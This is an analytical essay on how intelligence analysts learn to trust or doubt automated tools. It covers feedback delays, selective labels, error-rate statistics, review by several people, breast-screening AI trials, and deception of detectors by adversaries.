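The timed experiments fit rapid imagery work fairly well. An analyst who has seconds or minutes to accept a labelled vehicle is doing something close to the luggage and drone tasks, or to the aircraft task given to West Point cadets with limits of 7 and 10 seconds. Analysts in a hurry will probably miss more targets. They will probably also find it harder to reject a wrong label if the software has drawn its box before they look, though the evidence for this is less consistent. The sizes of these effects are unlikely to carry over, because the luggage task used novices and put a weapon in half the bags. Analysts may also be able to mark an image as uncertain or ask for another picture, which the experiments did not allow.

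A finding about five-second decisions is nearly irrelevant to an assessment that takes three weeks, because the analyst can reopen a source, reconsider a judgment the next day or ask a colleague. *Offloading Score* (2026) comes somewhat closer to this timescale. Participants built web applications in either one hour or four, using any AI tools they liked. But the study aimed to validate a measure of reliance, and it assumed that a valid measure would give higher scores under the shorter limit. Higher scores would therefore be only weak evidence that deadlines increase reliance, and they wouldn't show that the extra reliance was unwarranted.

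Over three weeks, the analyst lacks the capacity to read everything a search can return. Patterson and colleagues describe an analyst who had 24 hours to report on the command structures of a country that nobody had been following. His search returned 42,000 documents, and he estimated he could scan 15,000 in a day. Reading takes much longer. The four more persistent analysts in the simulation opened 86 documents in 310 minutes, or one every 3.6 minutes, including time spent searching and taking notes. At that pace, an analyst working seven hours a day for three weeks would get through about 1,750 documents, or 4% of the 42,000.

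Software that ranks or summarises the rest is therefore very attractive, but analysts cannot check all of its work. If checking a summary means reading the original for 3.6 minutes, it takes longer than the 1.4 minutes justified in the translation example. The check would be well worth doing for a summary that supports a key judgment, where an error might waste days of work or mislead a minister. It is also better to check such a summary early, before the analyst has built other conclusions on it.

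Summaries may also make checking harder. The analysts in the rocket study spent little time reasoning from raw observations to explanations. They mostly compared reports whose writers had already done that reasoning, and judged the reports by date, source and whether they were translations. Analysts thus routinely judged other people's interpretations long before language models. But they need these details to do it well, and a summary that merges forty reports into one paragraph may omit them.

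## How and when analysts learn that the machine was wrong

People can match their trust in a machine to its error rate only if they find out when it was wrong. A pilot who follows a bad instruction often sees the aircraft respond within seconds. A radiologist who recalls a woman for tests may get a biopsy result within weeks, but one who misses a cancer may not find out for years, if ever. An analyst who accepts a machine's summary of what a foreign government wants may never learn whether it was right.

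### Delay, completeness and clarity

Feedback varies in how soon it arrives, how many cases it covers and how clearly it shows what was true. The entries below are rough generalisations, not measurements.

| Decision | Delay | Cases in which the truth emerges | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot follows a cockpit instruction | Often seconds | Most | Usually clear |
| Radiologist recalls a woman for tests | Days or weeks | Nearly all | Usually clear |
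| Radiologist passes a mammogram as normal | Months or years | Cancers that later come to light | Unclear whether the cancer was visible at the time |
| Imagery analyst reports a flagged launcher | Hours to months | Those that someone checks with another source | Clear if the other source is good |
| Imagery analyst skips an unflagged image | Often never | Very few | Varies |
| Analyst judges a government's intentions | Months to decades | Some | Often disputed |

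Radiologists get fairly good feedback on false alarms but poor feedback on misses, some of which are discovered when a patient returns with symptoms. Imagery analysts are in a similar position, but they have no equivalent of the returning patient to reveal what they missed.

Delay also makes it harder to tell what went wrong. By the time an assessment fails, the analyst may have used a detector, a translation tool and several generated summaries. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), people played a game with several AI advisers whose effects showed only later, and they tended to assign blame incorrectly.

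### How errors stay hidden

Agencies tend to follow up on what a machine flags. If it flags a vehicle, an analyst can order another picture and learn whether it was a launcher, but analysts rarely order another picture of a field that looks empty. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of patients whose final diagnosis is available only if they had the test.

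Suppose an agency uses the detector with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate to search 100,000 images, of which 500 contain a target. If it follows up only the alerts, it learns of all 4,975 false ones and none of the 50 misses. The detector seems to raise too many alerts, so the agency makes it stricter. If this halves the false alerts but lowers the hit rate to 80%, the share of alerts that are correct rises from 8% to 14%. That looks like progress, but the misses double to 100 without anyone noticing. Checking a random sample of unflagged images might not reveal the problem, because even 1,000 of them would probably include no missed targets at the original setting.

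Acting on a warning can also remove the evidence that would have shown whether it was right. Suppose software picks out messages that suggest an attack on an embassy, the embassy closes for a week, and nothing happens. Either the software was wrong or the closure deterred the attackers. Analysts may trust the software too little if they count the episode as a false alarm, or too much if they count it as a success. Doctors have the same difficulty when a patient they treated early for a suspected infection stays well. But a hospital can compare thousands of treated and untreated patients, while an agency rarely has enough similar embassies for such a comparison.

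In other cases the outcome stays secret or disputed. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, imagine a forecast of whether China and Japan will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. If the date passes without one, a forecaster who gave the clash a high probability can say that it almost happened or is still coming, and may be right. An analyst who likes a tool can excuse its failures in the same way.

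### Learning which outputs to doubt

Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how experts' intuitions go wrong, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and the opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with "rapid and unequivocal" feedback. For example, nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, because infected infants show real signs and the nurses had seen enough cases to learn them.

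Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. Their explanation is that analysts may get ample feedback on short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

Knowing when to distrust a machine is probably a skill of the same kind. Users can learn to distrust a detector in snow if that is where it mostly fails, but they have much less to go on with a language model whose false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones. Even with good cues, analysts need to find out about errors soon and often. What they learn may also go out of date if their agency replaces its model every few months.

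Good feedback on one task can produce misplaced trust in another. An analyst may see a language model get names, dates and translations right every day, and come to trust what it writes about a government's intentions, where analysts get hardly any feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe people making this mistake about their own abilities, and it seems at least as easy to make about a machine's abilities.

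Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He confirmed his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands, and so gave them the disease. Software that ranks messages could also earn trust it doesn't deserve. If analysts read only the messages it ranks highly, every important message they find will be one it ranked highly, even if it missed others.

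### What a clean record proves

Suppose an analyst has verified n outputs of a tool and found no errors. If the tool's true error rate were e, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, where 3/n is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the error rate. The last column below assumes that the analyst learns the truth for 5% of outputs.

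| Verified outputs, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate | Outputs needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 600 |
| 300 | 1% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60,000 |

If an analyst handles 20 outputs a day and an average of one is later verified, it would take 300 working days with no errors among the verified cases to support the claim that the tool is wrong less than 1% of the time. A single error among those 300 cases would raise the upper limit on the tool's error rate to about 1.6%.

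Most analysts will form an opinion of the tool long before they have learned whether enough of its outputs were correct to judge it. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, an analyst who has used it 500 times has received about five wrong outputs. If the analyst has learned the truth about only 25 of the 500, there is a 78% chance that all 25 were correct.

The rule assumes that the verified cases are representative of the rest. Suppose 1,000 of the 6,000 outputs come from cloudy images, and the tool is wrong on a tenth of those and never wrong otherwise. If analysts can verify only the clear images, all 300 verified cases will be correct and the calculated limit will be 1%, but the true error rate is 1.7%. An opponent can deliberately break the same assumption by letting a tool build up a good record before deceiving it.

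Misses are the hardest errors to rule out. To show that a detector misses fewer than 10% of launchers, an agency needs to test it on about 30 known launchers, and the detector must find them all. If one image in 10,000 contains a launcher, the agency would have to search about 300,000 images by some independent method to find that many.

### What feedback does to reliance

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people need feedback to adjust their reliance. Students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI model, GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. In each of the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer with some students and a wrong one with others. In half the conditions, students saw the correct answer after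 each conversation.

In the third experiment, which had 420 students, the last question was one that the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence. The AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students saw only a one-line hint. These are the results for those who had a conversation:

| The AI's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
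|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who received feedback relied far more on the AI that had been right, but without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference to how much students relied on it. They may still have had some suspicion. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the always-wrong AI as wrong more often than the always-right one, yet the two persuaded them about equally often (89% and 90%).

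Feedback did not protect every student from the AI's final error. Those who had seen the AI proved right four times were the most likely to abandon a correct answer for its wrong one. It was reasonable for them to take its advice seriously, though four cases are very few. In an agency, accurate feedback on a good tool may therefore increase commission errors when the tool eventually fails.

The participants were undergraduates answering two-option questions in one sitting, and the AI was trying to persuade them, so the percentages should not carry over to analysts. The direction of the effect seems more likely to carry over, because analysts can't adjust to errors they have no sign of. They may have signs other than feedback, however. Jones and colleagues cite studies in which people without feedback judged human advisers partly by whether the adviser confidently agreed with them. This test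 works if the person is usually right. Jones and colleagues prevented students from using it by having both the always-right and the always-wrong AI agree with them on two of the first four questions, so the amount of agreement gave no clue to the AI's accuracy. An analyst who judges a tool by agreement will trust it most where both make the same mistake.

Even when people promptly learn whether an AI was correct, their stated trust in it often stays the same. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 trials involving 240 people. In each trial, a person used an AI, saw whether it was correct and then estimated how likely it was to be correct in future. The estimate did not change in 67% of trials. When it did, the average change was about the size that a Bayesian calculation would give.

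Some of the estimates that stayed the same may have been sensible. In the Bayesian model they used, a person's starting belief p₀ counts as if it came from S earlier cases. After c correct answers and f wrong ones, the new estimate is

(S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Someone who starts at 80% with S = 10 should move to 82% after one correct answer and to 73% after one wrong one. People who round to the nearest five would report no change after the correct answer. With S = 1,000, a wrong answer should lower the estimate by less than 0.1 percentage points. A long-serving analyst who barely changes their estimate after one failure may therefore be reasoning correctly, provided the earlier successes were verified.

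### Letting the machine fail in training

An agency can also give trainees feedback before real work starts by letting them see the machine fail. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. They measured complacency by how much of the available information people looked at before accepting a recommendation. Experiencing rare failures during training significantly reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. When the aid was wrong, commission errors were associated with high complacency, but not every complacent person made one.

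The benefit seems to be specific to the kind of failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, also studied 24 people. Some experienced faults that the aid failed to announce, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who experienced the misses were less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they were no more careful with the aid's diagnoses and made no fewer commission errors. Skitka's students, who received an explanation of both errors, made fewer commission errors but no fewer omission errors.

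If this holds for analysts, an exercise full of missed launchers would not teach them to question a wrong label, so they would need practice with both kinds of error. But the experiment had only 24 participants, so a modest effect on commission errors could easily have gone undetected. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic and concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That is compatible with the experiments if "prevent" means "eliminate".

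### Planted weapons in baggage X-rays

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so ordinary work gives them almost no feedback on whether they would spot one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe messages that tell screeners when they have caught or missed an artificial threat, or raised an alarm when there was none. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to suggestions for radar operators and factory inspectors that Donald Broadbent discussed in 1964.

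The artificial threats also make targets less rare, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years (*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, 2025). The system put them in 2.9% of bags. At first, about 100 were enough to give a rough but usable score for one screener. By the end, nearly 200 were needed because most screeners were catching almost all of them.

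The scores predicted how well screeners did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. The odds of catching an item rose by nearly half with each standard deviation increase in score. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they caught of the artificial ones.

One reason may be that some artificial threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 such images. About a third showed visible flaws or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners might learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. Buser and colleagues also warn that when the system reports no artificial threat, a screener may wrongly assume that the bag is safe.

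An intelligence agency could plant launchers in satellite images, much as researchers inserted known mammograms into a hospital's routine work. At the airport's rate, an analyst who views 500 images a day would see about 15 planted launchers daily and have a usable score in seven working days.

That score, however, would measure the analyst's vigilance rather than the detector's reliability. The X-ray machines that Buser and colleagues studied had no automatic explosive detection, so their results provide no evidence about trust in a machine. A US aviation-security test plan by Maguire and Dunn comes closer to the analyst's situation because it proposed using artificial threats with screeners who judge which of an automatic detector's alarms are genuine.

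To teach analysts about a detector, an agency would have to plant launchers in the images before the software processes them, so that it flags some and misses others. Analysts would then see the kind of miss that ordinary follow-up never reveals. The lesson would be reliable only if the detector handled planted launchers as it handles real ones, and the lesson would not cover launcher types the agency doesn't know about. The agency would also have to remove every planted launcher before a report reached a commander.

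Errors planted in written work could include a sentence whose meaning is reversed in translation or an unsupported claim added to a summary. An analyst who reads ten summaries a day, 3% of them with a planted error, would need about 333 working days to see 100 errors. The analyst could learn from these errors how often summaries misstate their sources, but not how often a model's assessments of a foreign government are wrong.

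### Forecasts that someone scored

Some of the most difficult intelligence judgments eventually get a clear answer. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had assigned the forecasts numerical probabilities in internal reports, and two outside experts later established what had happened.

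The forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. The analysts scored 0.074, while someone who gave every event a probability equal to the overall share that happened would have scored 0.240.

Their main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Moving the forecasts further from 50%, for instance from 75% to 90%, cut the typical gap between forecast probability and actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Some of that improvement may come from choosing and testing the correction on the same forecasts.

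Tetlock and Mellers suspect that many of the questions were easy. More than half of the forecasts had nearly perfect scores, and the experts rated difficulty after the outcomes were known. The follow-up study *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* found similar accuracy and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts expressed in words. It found no support for the idea that easy topics explained most of the skill. Still, 96% of the original forecasts were for less than a year ahead, so the results do not contradict Kahneman and Klein's doubts about long-term judgments.

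Mandel and Barnes could score 39% of the 3,881 judgments in the reports. They excluded the quarter that explained past or current events and the 15% that were conditional, of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Others had no numerical probability, or an outcome too ambiguous to score. An agency that judged a drafting tool by such a record would learn little about how well the tool explains events.

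*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, and so do not know how accurate they are. The Canadian forecasts came from people, but an agency could keep the same kind of record for a language model. To show whether analysts were right to change their minds, it would need to record the model's forecast, the analyst's own forecast before seeing it, the final forecast and the outcome.

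The Canadian division produced about 220 scorable forecasts a year, or 15 per analyst. At that rate, the division would take about 16 months to produce 300 forecasts, and a single analyst would take 20 years. Analysts who make long-term judgments may therefore have to rely more on their agency's records than on their own experience with a model to learn how far to trust it.

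## Review by several people

If an analyst never learns that a tool was wrong, a colleague may still notice. Most intelligence assessments pass through several other people before a minister or general reads them. Airlines put two pilots in a cockpit, and many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. This helps more when the second person makes different mistakes from the first.

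### When both people miss the same error

If two reviewers each miss a share p of errors, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given error is p². For example, if each misses 30%, that chance is 9%, and the second reviewer catches 70% of the errors the first missed.

To allow for related misses, score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p), so the correlation between the two scores is

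ρ = [P(both miss) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

which rearranges to

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Both miss the error | Second reviewer misses an error that the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 65% |
| 1 | 30% | 100% |

Two reviewers who never speak can still have correlated misses if they look at the same machine output. Suppose a detector marks 80% of launchers, and each of two analysts misses 10% of the marked ones and 60% of the unmarked ones. Each analyst misses 20% overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss 4% of launchers, but here both miss 8% (0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.6²), a correlation (ρ) of 0.25. Of the launchers both miss, 90% are unmarked.

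Sharing a draft has a similar effect, because both reviewers follow the same argument and neither sees what the writer left out. Missing evidence is a worse problem, because if nothing in the file contradicts a false claim, every reviewer will probably accept it, however careful they are.

Each reviewer may also expect the other to do the checking. This raises ρ if both neglect the same items, but even without any correlation it can do harm by raising p for both reviewers.

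An agency can also push the correlation below zero, for instance by asking the second analyst to start with the images the software left unmarked. However, any second reviewer adds false objections. If two people each wrongly object to 10% of sound statements and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will object to 19% of those statements, and someone then has to settle the disagreements.

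### Crews with an unreliable aid

In Skitka's follow-up experiment with the cockpit aid, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which simulated a real co-pilot's other duties.

Students working alone or in pairs missed an average of 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Pairs did not differ significantly from students working alone on either measure. If a student alone missed about 31% of the unannounced events, two observers who made errors independently would both have missed about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. With 48 pairs and 48 solo students, a difference that large would almost certainly have been significant, though a small benefit could have gone undetected.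 A co-pilot who spotted something also had to tell the pilot, so some of the errors may have come from poor communication.

In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a parallel simulation with professional crews. Automation bias persisted, and neither training nor prompts to verify made a difference. After a false engine-fire warning, some crews also reported having seen other signs of fire that had not been there. Single pilots had made the same error in earlier work, so adding a second person did not eliminate it. The simulation is good evidence that a machine can mislead two professionals at once. But as Skitka points out, it had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it provides little evidence of how much the second person helped.

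Holding people accountable for their work had a clearer effect. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to justify their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. An agency that holds its reviewers accountable mostly for meeting deadlines can't count on the same benefit.

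### Leaving it to the partner

The crew experiments counted errors, so they could not show whether people with a partner checked less. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured checking directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. An automated system reported the state of a reaction chamber 144 times, and participants could verify each report by opening two readings. Some participants worked alone. The others believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the team's result would count.

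| | Reports fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| A person working alone | 112 |
| One member of a pair | 85 |
| At least one member of a pair | 125 |
| Two unrelated people who each check 112 (calculated) | 137 |

People with a partner each checked significantly less than people working alone. Their checking declined slightly over the session, while people working alone checked slightly more. Together, the two partners did not check significantly more than one person working alone. Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing, the tendency to try less hard in a group, can cancel the benefit of a second person.

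That may be a little too pessimistic. There were probably only nine pairs, too few to rule out a useful gain, and on these figures the second person added about half of what an equally diligent partner would have. Partners also didn't tend to miss the same reports. Two people who each checked 85 reports independently would cover about 119 between them, and the pairs covered 125, so the whole loss came from each person checking less.

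That experiment could not measure missed failures because the automation never failed. Cymek's later *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. People with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pairs' combined performance was no better than one person's. When people with a partner expected feedback on their own performance afterwards, they checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

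This looks like an easy remedy for imagery, where planted launchers would show which reviewer missed them, but it would be harder to apply to political assessments. Adding reviewers is not an obvious substitute. According to Cymek and colleagues, Scott Sagan calculated in 2004 that if each additional person makes the others about 15% less reliable, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews can do worse.

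### Second readers in breast screening

Breast screening shows what happens when a programme adds AI to a system in which two people already review each case. In Germany, two radiologists first read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with at least one senior radiologist and decide together whether to recall the woman for tests.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study that compared this system with and without AI and covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software tagged mammograms it classified as clearly normal, and radiologists saw that tag before they started reading. For highly suspicious mammograms, the radiologist read first, and the software raised an alert, called a "safety net", only if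 the radiologist had judged the mammogram normal.

A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists used the AI viewer. For 59% of the group, only one did, and the other did not see the AI's results in the viewer.

The Swedish MASAI trial changed the review system more radically, using software to score each woman's risk and the score to determine whether one or two radiologists read her mammogram. The software also marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives results for the first 80,033 women, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on the whole trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

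| | Two radiologists, no AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM: cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| PRAIM: women recalled per 1,000 | 38.3 | 37.4 |
| MASAI, first 80,033 women: cancers found per 1,000 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| MASAI, first 80,033 women: recalled per 1,000 | 20 | 22 |
| MASAI, all women: cancers missed at screening and found later, per 1,000 | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| MASAI, all women: share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

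The AI also cut the number of readings in MASAI by 44%. Since standard screening needs two readings per woman, only one radiologist must have read the mammograms of nearly nine in ten women in the AI group. PRAIM did not directly measure how much the AI reduced workload. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged normal and 67 seconds on the rest. If they had not read the mammograms tagged normal, the workload would have fallen by 57% and the detection rate would still have been about 17% higher than without AI.

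These good results make it hard to argue that AI support damages screening overall, but they don't show whether individual radiologists relied on the software too much. In MASAI, the AI group differed from the comparison group in the number of readers, which women got a second reader, and the marks on the images. The gain from better marks could easily hide a loss from over-reliance.

PRAIM provides weak evidence that radiologists who used the AI viewer may have trusted its "normal" tag and looked less carefully. Among mammograms that the software tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 women in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000) and 25 in 107,164 women in the control group (0.23 per 1,000). But they sent about the same share of these women to a conference in both groups (5.2% with AI and 5.1% without), which would be unexpected if those using the AI viewer had stopped looking.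 The numbers of cancers are also small, and some radiologists chose their viewer after seeing the tag in the worklist. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted their main results for that choice, but not these counts.

Even if over-reliance explained the whole difference, it would amount to about 16 cancers. The safety net led radiologists to change their minds in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them.

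Other programmes have used the software more like a separate reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* describes a programme in which AI picked out cases for an extra review after two radiologists had read them. Across about 28,800 cases, the extra review found 24 more cancers and led to 70 more women being recalled. A tool can therefore help find cancers that two radiologists have missed, presumably because it misses different cancers than they do.

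For imagery analysts, the German safety net is probably the most useful model. It doesn't interfere with the analyst's first search, and it alerts the analyst only when the software's result differs from theirs. But because targets such as missile sites are so rare, most of its alerts could be false.

### Reviewing a written assessment

Two radiologists who read the same mammogram both have the image in front of them, but the people who review an intelligence assessment often have much less of the underlying evidence.

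An analyst's supervisor usually reads the draft first and checks whether the argument is sound and answers the question. Editors then work to make the draft clear and consistent with earlier assessments. The analyst also coordinates the draft with other offices, and often with other agencies, whose specialists can propose changes or object. In a National Intelligence Estimate, the most formal joint product of the US agencies, an agency that still disagrees can record its dissent in the text.

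Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets the common standards for analysis. It dates from 2007, and the Director of National Intelligence revised it in 2015. It covers sources, uncertainty and alternatives, and also requires analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, argue logically and explain when a judgment has changed. Agencies must also evaluate their finished products against these standards. A reviewer can check most of them by reading the product, but not the standard that judgments be accurate.

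Later reviewers typically see prose and citations. They may be able to open a cited report if they have the clearance and time, but the report is someone's summary of an interview or an intercept. Reports often describe human sources only in general terms to protect them. An editor can notice that a paragraph relies on one report but can't tell whether the source was lying.

In nursing, an independent double check of a medicine means that two people verify it separately. Human Reliability, a consultancy, distinguishes this from a "primed" check, in which the first person tells the second what to expect, which can lead the second to confirm a mistake. A reviewer who receives a finished draft is always primed to some degree. Double-checking is popular, but a 2020 systematic review cited by the consultancy found too little evidence to say whether it reduces medication errors.

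Generated text adds another layer between the reviewer and the evidence. If an analyst drafts from a machine-written summary and cites the original reports, a supervisor may assume that the analyst has read them. To check the summary, the supervisor would need to know which sentences came from the software and open at least some of the sources behind them.

### The source called Curveball

In October 2002, the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had mobile factories for making biological weapons. The presidential commission that investigated the agencies' failures on Iraq reported in 2005 that virtually all of the information about these factories came from one Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. The case did not involve AI, but it is a clear example of many reviewers relying on the same flawed input.

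German intelligence officers questioned Curveball in Germany and passed what he told them to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001 without establishing for itself whether he was reliable. Analysts found the reports detailed and technically plausible. The only American official who met him before the war came away with doubts. CIA officers raised further doubts about him in late 2002 and early 2003, but the commission found that the agencies failed to pass these doubts on to policymakers.

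In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that four sources had described the mobile factories. The corroboration was weaker than it sounded. The Defense Intelligence Agency had judged one of the four, a source other than Curveball, to be a fabricator in May 2002, but his report stayed in use because nobody had properly withdrawn it. CIA officers did not question Curveball themselves until March 2004, and the agency withdrew his reports that May.

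A reviewer could have counted nearly 100 reports and several agencies in agreement, but almost all of that evidence depended on whether one man was telling the truth. If there was a 30% chance that he was lying, and ten reviewers all approved the assessment by accepting his reports, the chance that he was lying would still be 30%.

The agencies could disagree. In the same estimate, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on Iraq's nuclear programme, and the Air Force dissented on the purpose of Iraq's drones. Both could use their own expertise to interpret evidence that others had also seen. On the mobile factories, expertise in biological weapons helped reviewers judge whether Curveball's story was technically possible, but not whether it had happened.

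A language model could reproduce this failure by summarizing 100 reports from one source as "multiple reports" that support a claim. Analysts could also use a model to help prevent the failure, by tracing reports back to their common origin. In either case, a reviewer needs to know how many separate sources there are and what evidence there is that they are reliable.

### Second readings and second signatures

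Each kind of review checks some things independently and takes others on trust.

| Form of review | What the reviewer starts from | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Another analyst searches the image before seeing any boxes | The image | Independent reading |
| Another analyst receives the image with the software's boxes | The image and the same machine output | Independent reading of what is in the boxes, much less so elsewhere |
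| Another office checks the draft against its own sources | The draft and separate evidence | Independent reading, where the sources really are separate |
| Another office checks the draft against the same reports | The draft and shared evidence | Independent interpretation, but a second signature on the facts |
| A supervisor or editor reads the draft | Prose and citations | A check on the argument, but a second signature on the facts |
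| An official approves the draft without opening any sources | The draft and earlier approvals | A second signature |

A second signature makes someone responsible, and a reviewer who expects to answer for the accuracy of what they sign may check it more carefully. But an agency should not count the signature as another 70% chance of catching a machine's error.

An intelligence agency could measure what its reviewers add. Suppose it planted 100 errors in generated summaries and had an analyst and a supervisor review them separately, in their usual way. If each missed 30 errors, including 20 that both missed, the correlation between their misses would be (0.20 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.5. Repeating the exercise with new errors, but giving the supervisor the source reports before the summary, would show whether reading in that order lowers the correlation.

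## An adversary who deceives sensors and analysts

Reviewers who share the same evidence can all be wrong by accident or because an opponent has deliberately misled them. Camouflage, decoys, forged documents and altered images can mislead the software, the analyst and everyone who checks the analyst's work in the same way. Intelligence agencies call this denial and deception. Denial hides true information from an observer, and deception supplies false information meant to be believed.

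### When the opponent chooses the errors

A hospital can measure the error rate of its detection software on past patients and expect roughly the same rate next month, as long as the patients and scanners stay similar. An intelligence agency with an adversary can't assume this, because its software's error rate depends on what the adversary has learned about the software, what the adversary wants analysts to believe, and how much effort the adversary will put into deceiving them.

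Deception may hardly change a detector's overall error rate. Suppose a detector is wrong on 200 of 10,000 images, or 2%. Twenty of the images show a missile unit, which then finds a way to park that makes the detector miss it nine times in ten. The detector now makes 18 errors on those 20 images and about 200 on the rest, so its error rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%. An agency that tracked only the overall rate would probably attribute the rise to chance.

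Models may also go out of date even if no one studies them closely. Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, warns that models trained on a fixed set of pictures may quickly become obsolete as adversaries modify equipment and practise deception. The problem is worst in targeting, where the software may have to tell a T-72 tank from a T-90, not just a tank from a truck. Developers need new labelled pictures to keep up, but security classification rules often deny them access. Pierson, who used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, gives this warning despite mainly arguing that agencies use too little computer vision.

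Written reports have a similar problem. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, argues that language models make it easier for agents to invent plausible intelligence and harder for their handlers to notice. Image generators can supply matching photographs and documents, which used to require, in most cases, an intelligence service's help. Mulligan, a former CIA officer, offers this as a forecast and gives no count of fabricators. His forecast requires only the fairly safe assumption that some people will lie for money when lying gets easier.

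### What a human reviewer adds

The value of human review depends on whom the deception fools.

| What the deception fools | Example | What human review is worth |
|---|---|---|
| The software, but not a person viewing the original | A launcher with markings that confuse the detector but look odd to an analyst | A lot, if the analyst opens the image |
| A person, but not the software | A generated image with statistical traces that the eye cannot see | Little, and it does harm if the person overrules a correct alert |
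| Both | A good decoy | Little, unless the reviewer has other evidence |

When a deception fools only the software, an analyst who opens a false alert will see what is wrong with it. But if the markings make the detector miss the launcher, an analyst who looks only at flagged images will never see it, even though they could have recognised it.

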